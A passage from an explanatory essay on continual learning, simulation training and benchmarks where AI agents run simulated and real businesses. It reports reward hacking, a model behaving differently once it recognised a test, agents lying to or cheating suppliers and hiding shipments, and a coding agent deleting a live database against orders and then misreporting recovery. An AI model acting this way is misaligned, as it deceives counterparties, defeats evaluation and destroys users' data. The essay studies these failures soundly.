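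A more serious reply concerns safety. Engineers can test a frozen policy thoroughly before they release it, while a policy that keeps learning may become one that nobody has tested. Behdin and colleagues answer that the world changes, so the original tests stop applying and the frozen policy can become unsafe too. They are right, but this doesn't show that a learning policy is safer. Composer, for example, learned to exploit its reward while its developers were watching. Behdin and colleagues do recommend keeping a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly, and checking the system continually instead of only before release.

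They are less sure about adaptation through the model's input. They allow that the input can work like a memory that the agent carries from step to step, so a model with fixed weights may still count as a continual learner. They consider it an open question whether a limited input is enough to explore well and to trace delayed results to their causes.

### Learning every job beforehand

Patel made a more practical argument in a December 2025 essay. He noted that developers pay a supply chain of companies to teach models to use browsers and spreadsheets, although people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might ever need. He reasoned that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

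Patel himself grants that it makes sense to teach common tools once and share the result among all copies of a model. Even if agents could learn to use a spreadsheet on the job, having a million copies each do so would waste time. His stronger point is that much of a job consists of knowledge specific to one company. A developer can teach every agent to read a contract, but if one shop's largest customer refuses deliveries on Fridays, the agent there has to learn that on the job unless somebody writes it down.

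The shop's agent also makes only 365 daily decisions, which is too few to learn to read, negotiate and keep accounts from scratch. So although the big world hypothesis gives the owner a reason to keep the agent learning on the job, it doesn't justify skipping training beforehand.

### What randomizing a simulator can fix

A policy usually does worse in the real world than in the simulator where it trained. Researchers call this difference the *sim-to-real gap*. For robots, Behdin and colleagues attribute it to friction and mass that are hard to model, to rendered images that differ from camera images, and to delays between sensing and moving. Joints also wear, so even an accurate simulator goes out of date.

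Small errors can matter. A mug that leaves the gripper at speed $v$ slides a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where μ measures the friction between mug and table and $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. If the simulator sets μ to 0.3, an arm that has to slide the mug 30 centimetres learns to release it at about 1.33 metres per second. On a real table where μ is 0.2, the same push sends the mug 45 centimetres. If the edge is 40 centimetres away, the mug falls.

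*Domain randomization* gives the simulator new settings in each episode, so that the agent learns a policy that works across all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

Here ξ stands for the settings, such as friction and mass, $P$ is the range of values the designer chose, and $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected return of policy π with those settings. Suppose μ now varies between 0.2 and 0.4. The arm can learn a gentler push of 1.2 metres per second, which never sends the mug further than 37 centimetres. At the highest friction, the mug stops after 18 centimetres and needs another push. An arm with a memory can do better, because randomization can teach it to nudge the mug, estimate the table's friction from how far the mug slides, and adjust the next push.

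Simulated training can't prepare the arm for something the simulator leaves out. If someone spills water and the friction coefficient μ drops to 0.05, the gentle push the arm learned in training would send the mug well over a metre. A designer can widen the range of μ used in training, but the safest push becomes weaker as the range grows, and no value of μ represents a cable lying across the table.

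Closing most of the gap between simulation and reality before a robot starts work is valuable. Behdin and colleagues mention that better methods cut the real grasps needed to train one kind of robot from 580,000 to 5,000. They object that randomization and similar methods still try to close the gap in advance, but a reduction that large gives a designer good reason to simulate first, even if the robot also needs to learn afterwards.

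Randomization cannot fix every error in a shop's simulator. In the earlier pricing example, full price beats discounts only after 30 days without a sale. Suppose a designer builds the simulator from the records of a shop that runs a sale every week. Every full-price day in those records earned £50, so the simulated customers always spend £50 a day at full price. Even if the designer varied this figure between £25 and £75, the agent would still learn to discount every day for £200. It would never discover that permanent full price earns £100 a day more, because varying how much the simulated customers spend does not make them remember past sales.

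### Two simulated businesses

Some researchers have built simulated businesses where decisions do have lasting effects. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company for 500 days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients, and its score is the cash it holds at the end. If its cash falls below zero, the run ends.

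The agent can't see how satisfied its customers are, so it has to judge from cancellations, complaints and sales. Customers' tastes drift and the economy rises and falls. A competitor also catches up when the agent improves its product. Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times:

| Agent | Cash after its best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
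| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | not reported |

Across all the models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, and 13 models lost money even in their best run. An owner with only one company should pay more attention to the bankruptcies than to the best runs. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second by best run, but its other two companies failed around day 190.

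The fixed rules, which use no language model, beat every agent. They keep prices constant and concentrate advertising and development on a few groups of customers. However, Chen and colleagues chose these rules by trying many versions in the simulator and reporting the best, while each agent had to learn about the company during a single run. The comparison therefore shows that a simple policy can succeed, but not that an owner could have picked it in advance.

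The agents learned something while they worked, even though the software that ran them erased their history at the start of each simulated week and kept only the notes they had written. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 spent more of their advertising budget on the best channel for each group of customers than random choice would have done. Opus 4.8 used past cancellations to estimate which customers would leave next, and Fable 5 was still revising its plans near the end. These are examples of a model with fixed weights adapting to a business it had never seen, though a bankruptcy rate of one in three is high for what they learned.

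Chen and colleagues changed the simulation to find out what made the task hard. Removing the competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a changing world was a large part of the difficulty. When they shortened the run to 50 days, every model they tested still finished with less cash than it started with. They conclude that models struggle to coordinate decisions even towards a short-term goal. The shorter test may be a little harsh, since a new company has to pay for customers before it can earn much from them.

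Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simpler simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. The agent starts with $500 and finds suppliers by email, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Claude Opus 5 made $11,182 and Grok 4.7 made $10,537. Each simulated year cost $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, so a developer could run hundreds of simulated years for the price of one good copy of Slack.

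Newer models aren't always better at it. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that describes it. When a supplier went out of business or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trap. It ordered too little to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its score therefore partly reflects how it behaves when it believes it is being tested, which may differ from how it would run a real machine.

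Another weakness is that language models play the simulated suppliers, and Chen and colleagues warn that such suppliers can reward promises a real business would ignore. In one run that Andon Labs describes, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might have asked to see an invoice. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using explicit rules for almost every outcome, but rules can only include reactions the designers thought of.

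Models rank differently in the two simulations. Claude Fable 5 did best at running the software company, but its successor, Fable 5.1, made $5,422 from the vending machine, about a third of Astra's total. Choosing an agent for an online shop from either score alone would be unwise.

### Businesses with real customers

Agents have also run real businesses. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic reported in June that the shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

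In a second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better records and made them check prices and delivery times before quoting. Weeks with a loss became rare. Better procedures improved the agent's everyday decisions, but a person still had to catch its mistake over an unusual contract. The agent was ready to sign a deal fixing the price of a large quantity of onions in advance, until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

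These shops were an easy test, because the customers were mostly colleagues and Anthropic could cover the losses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is much closer to the open market, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google inventing their own businesses and trying to make a profit from the public. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on its page were losing money, with an average loss of about $183. Five of them had made 12 sales between them, and the other ten had made none.

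That contrasts sharply with the profits in Vending-Bench, but the tasks differ. A simulated vending machine already has people walking past, while the agents running these businesses had to think of something to sell and find customers. Many new businesses also lose money at first. A fairer test would put the same agent in charge of a real machine and a simulated copy of it, and compare its decisions.

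### Habits that resets may teach

Besides leaving gaps in what an agent knows, training in episodes might teach it bad habits. A reset repairs all damage, so the agent may learn to ignore the damage its failures cause. Suppose an agent can update a shop's customer database in two ways. A shortcut succeeds 90% of the time and destroys the database the other 10%, while a careful method succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise does no harm. If success scores 1 and any failure scores 0, the shortcut averages 0.9 and the careful method 0.8, so training will favour the shortcut. In a real shop, losing the database might cancel out the benefit of 100 successful updates, and the shortcut would then average 0.9 − 0.1 × 100, or −9.1.

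The problem is the reward, not the reset. If the trainer subtracts more than 1 point whenever the agent destroys the database, the careful method scores higher, and the simulator can still restore everything afterwards. But someone has to know beforehand which kinds of damage would be permanent outside the simulator.

Agents may also learn to ignore what happens after an episode ends. Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot, for example, threw itself forward in its last moments. Models running simulated companies behaved similarly. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers about halfway through. Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week, but its forecast on day 469 showed weekly spending on operations falling from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. This was sensible because only the cash counted, but a real owner would have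 been left with little or no business to sell.

It isn't clear that training caused any of this. The agents knew when the run would end and how it would be scored, so a careful person might have made the same cuts. The cause of the dishonesty that Andon Labs found is also unclear. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Perhaps training had taught them that a deceived supplier disappears at the next reset. But they may also have copied dishonest tactics from human writing, or taken an instruction to make as much money as possible too literally. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers and still made the most money, so neither episodic training nor competition makes dishonesty inevitable.

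It is also hard to tell whether training in simulation causes accidents in real use. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. An agent that had always practised on disposable databases might well behave like this, but so might one that misread its instructions or couldn't tell the live database from a test copy. Anthropic likewise only speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant discounts in the company's shop.

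The idea that resets make agents reckless is a reasonable conjecture, but no one has tested it directly. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks. One copy would start each task with everything repaired, while the other would work with its earlier damage still in place for a while. Researchers would then give both copies new work with a tempting but irreversible shortcut and count how often each took it. CRONOS comes closest, since it varied how often a robot's scene was reset, but it measured whether the robots could work in untidy scenes, not whether fewer resets made them more careful to avoid making a mess.

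Designers can limit the damage before they know the answer. After Lemkin's loss, Replit began separating the databases its agents used for development from the live ones. This protects the live data whether the agent is careless, confused or badly trained.

### Four questions for the shop

The owner can decide how much to simulate by asking four questions about each part of the agent's work. Can it be simulated at a reasonable price? Does the simulation react to the agent as the real thing would? Will reliable results arrive in time to correct a mistake? Can the shop repair a mistake that isn't caught?

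The first two answers determine how much the agent can learn from a copy, and the last two determine whether it can safely learn at work. The answers differ widely within one shop:

| Work | Copy it? | Does the copy react correctly? | Results in time? | Repairable? | Best approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock records | Cheaply | Yes | At once | Yes, from a backup | Train in simulation and freeze |
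| Replies to complaints | Roughly | Partly | Within days | Usually | Practise first, then keep learning |
| Prices | Roughly | Only if customers remember discounts | After a month or more | Yes, at some cost | Practise first, then learn within fixed limits |
| Supplier contracts | Only the documents | No | Often too late | Often not | Practise reading them, but leave approval to the owner |

The second question is the easiest to get wrong, because a copy can look convincing and still respond incorrectly to a change. The owner can test it against events that the designer didn't use to build it. Suppose the shop stopped its weekly discounts for two months last spring, and sales dipped for about 30 days before recovering. If the owner makes the same change in the copy, from the same starting point, it should show the same dip and recovery. A copy that misses the recovery may still be useful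 for checking that the agent never sets a price of zero, but the owner shouldn't use it to choose between discounts and full price. If the shop has never gone two months without a discount, the owner can't use its records to check whether the copy gets the recovery right.

For prices, the third and fourth questions depend on how much the shop can afford to lose. Moving from discounts to full price costs £4,500 before the agent observes any benefit. A shop with £20,000 in the bank can try this once and stay in business if it fails, but one with £3,000 can't, however good the change looks in simulation.

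Contracts fail most of the tests, but part of the work is still easy to practise in simulation. A developer can write hundreds of imaginary contracts, hide an exclusivity clause in some of them, and have a program check whether the agent finds it and adds it to the shop's list. This training would have prevented the £20,000 penalty in November. The agent couldn't learn from it whether a new supplier will deliver what it promises. To find out, the owner could telephone the supplier's other customers or place a small order first.
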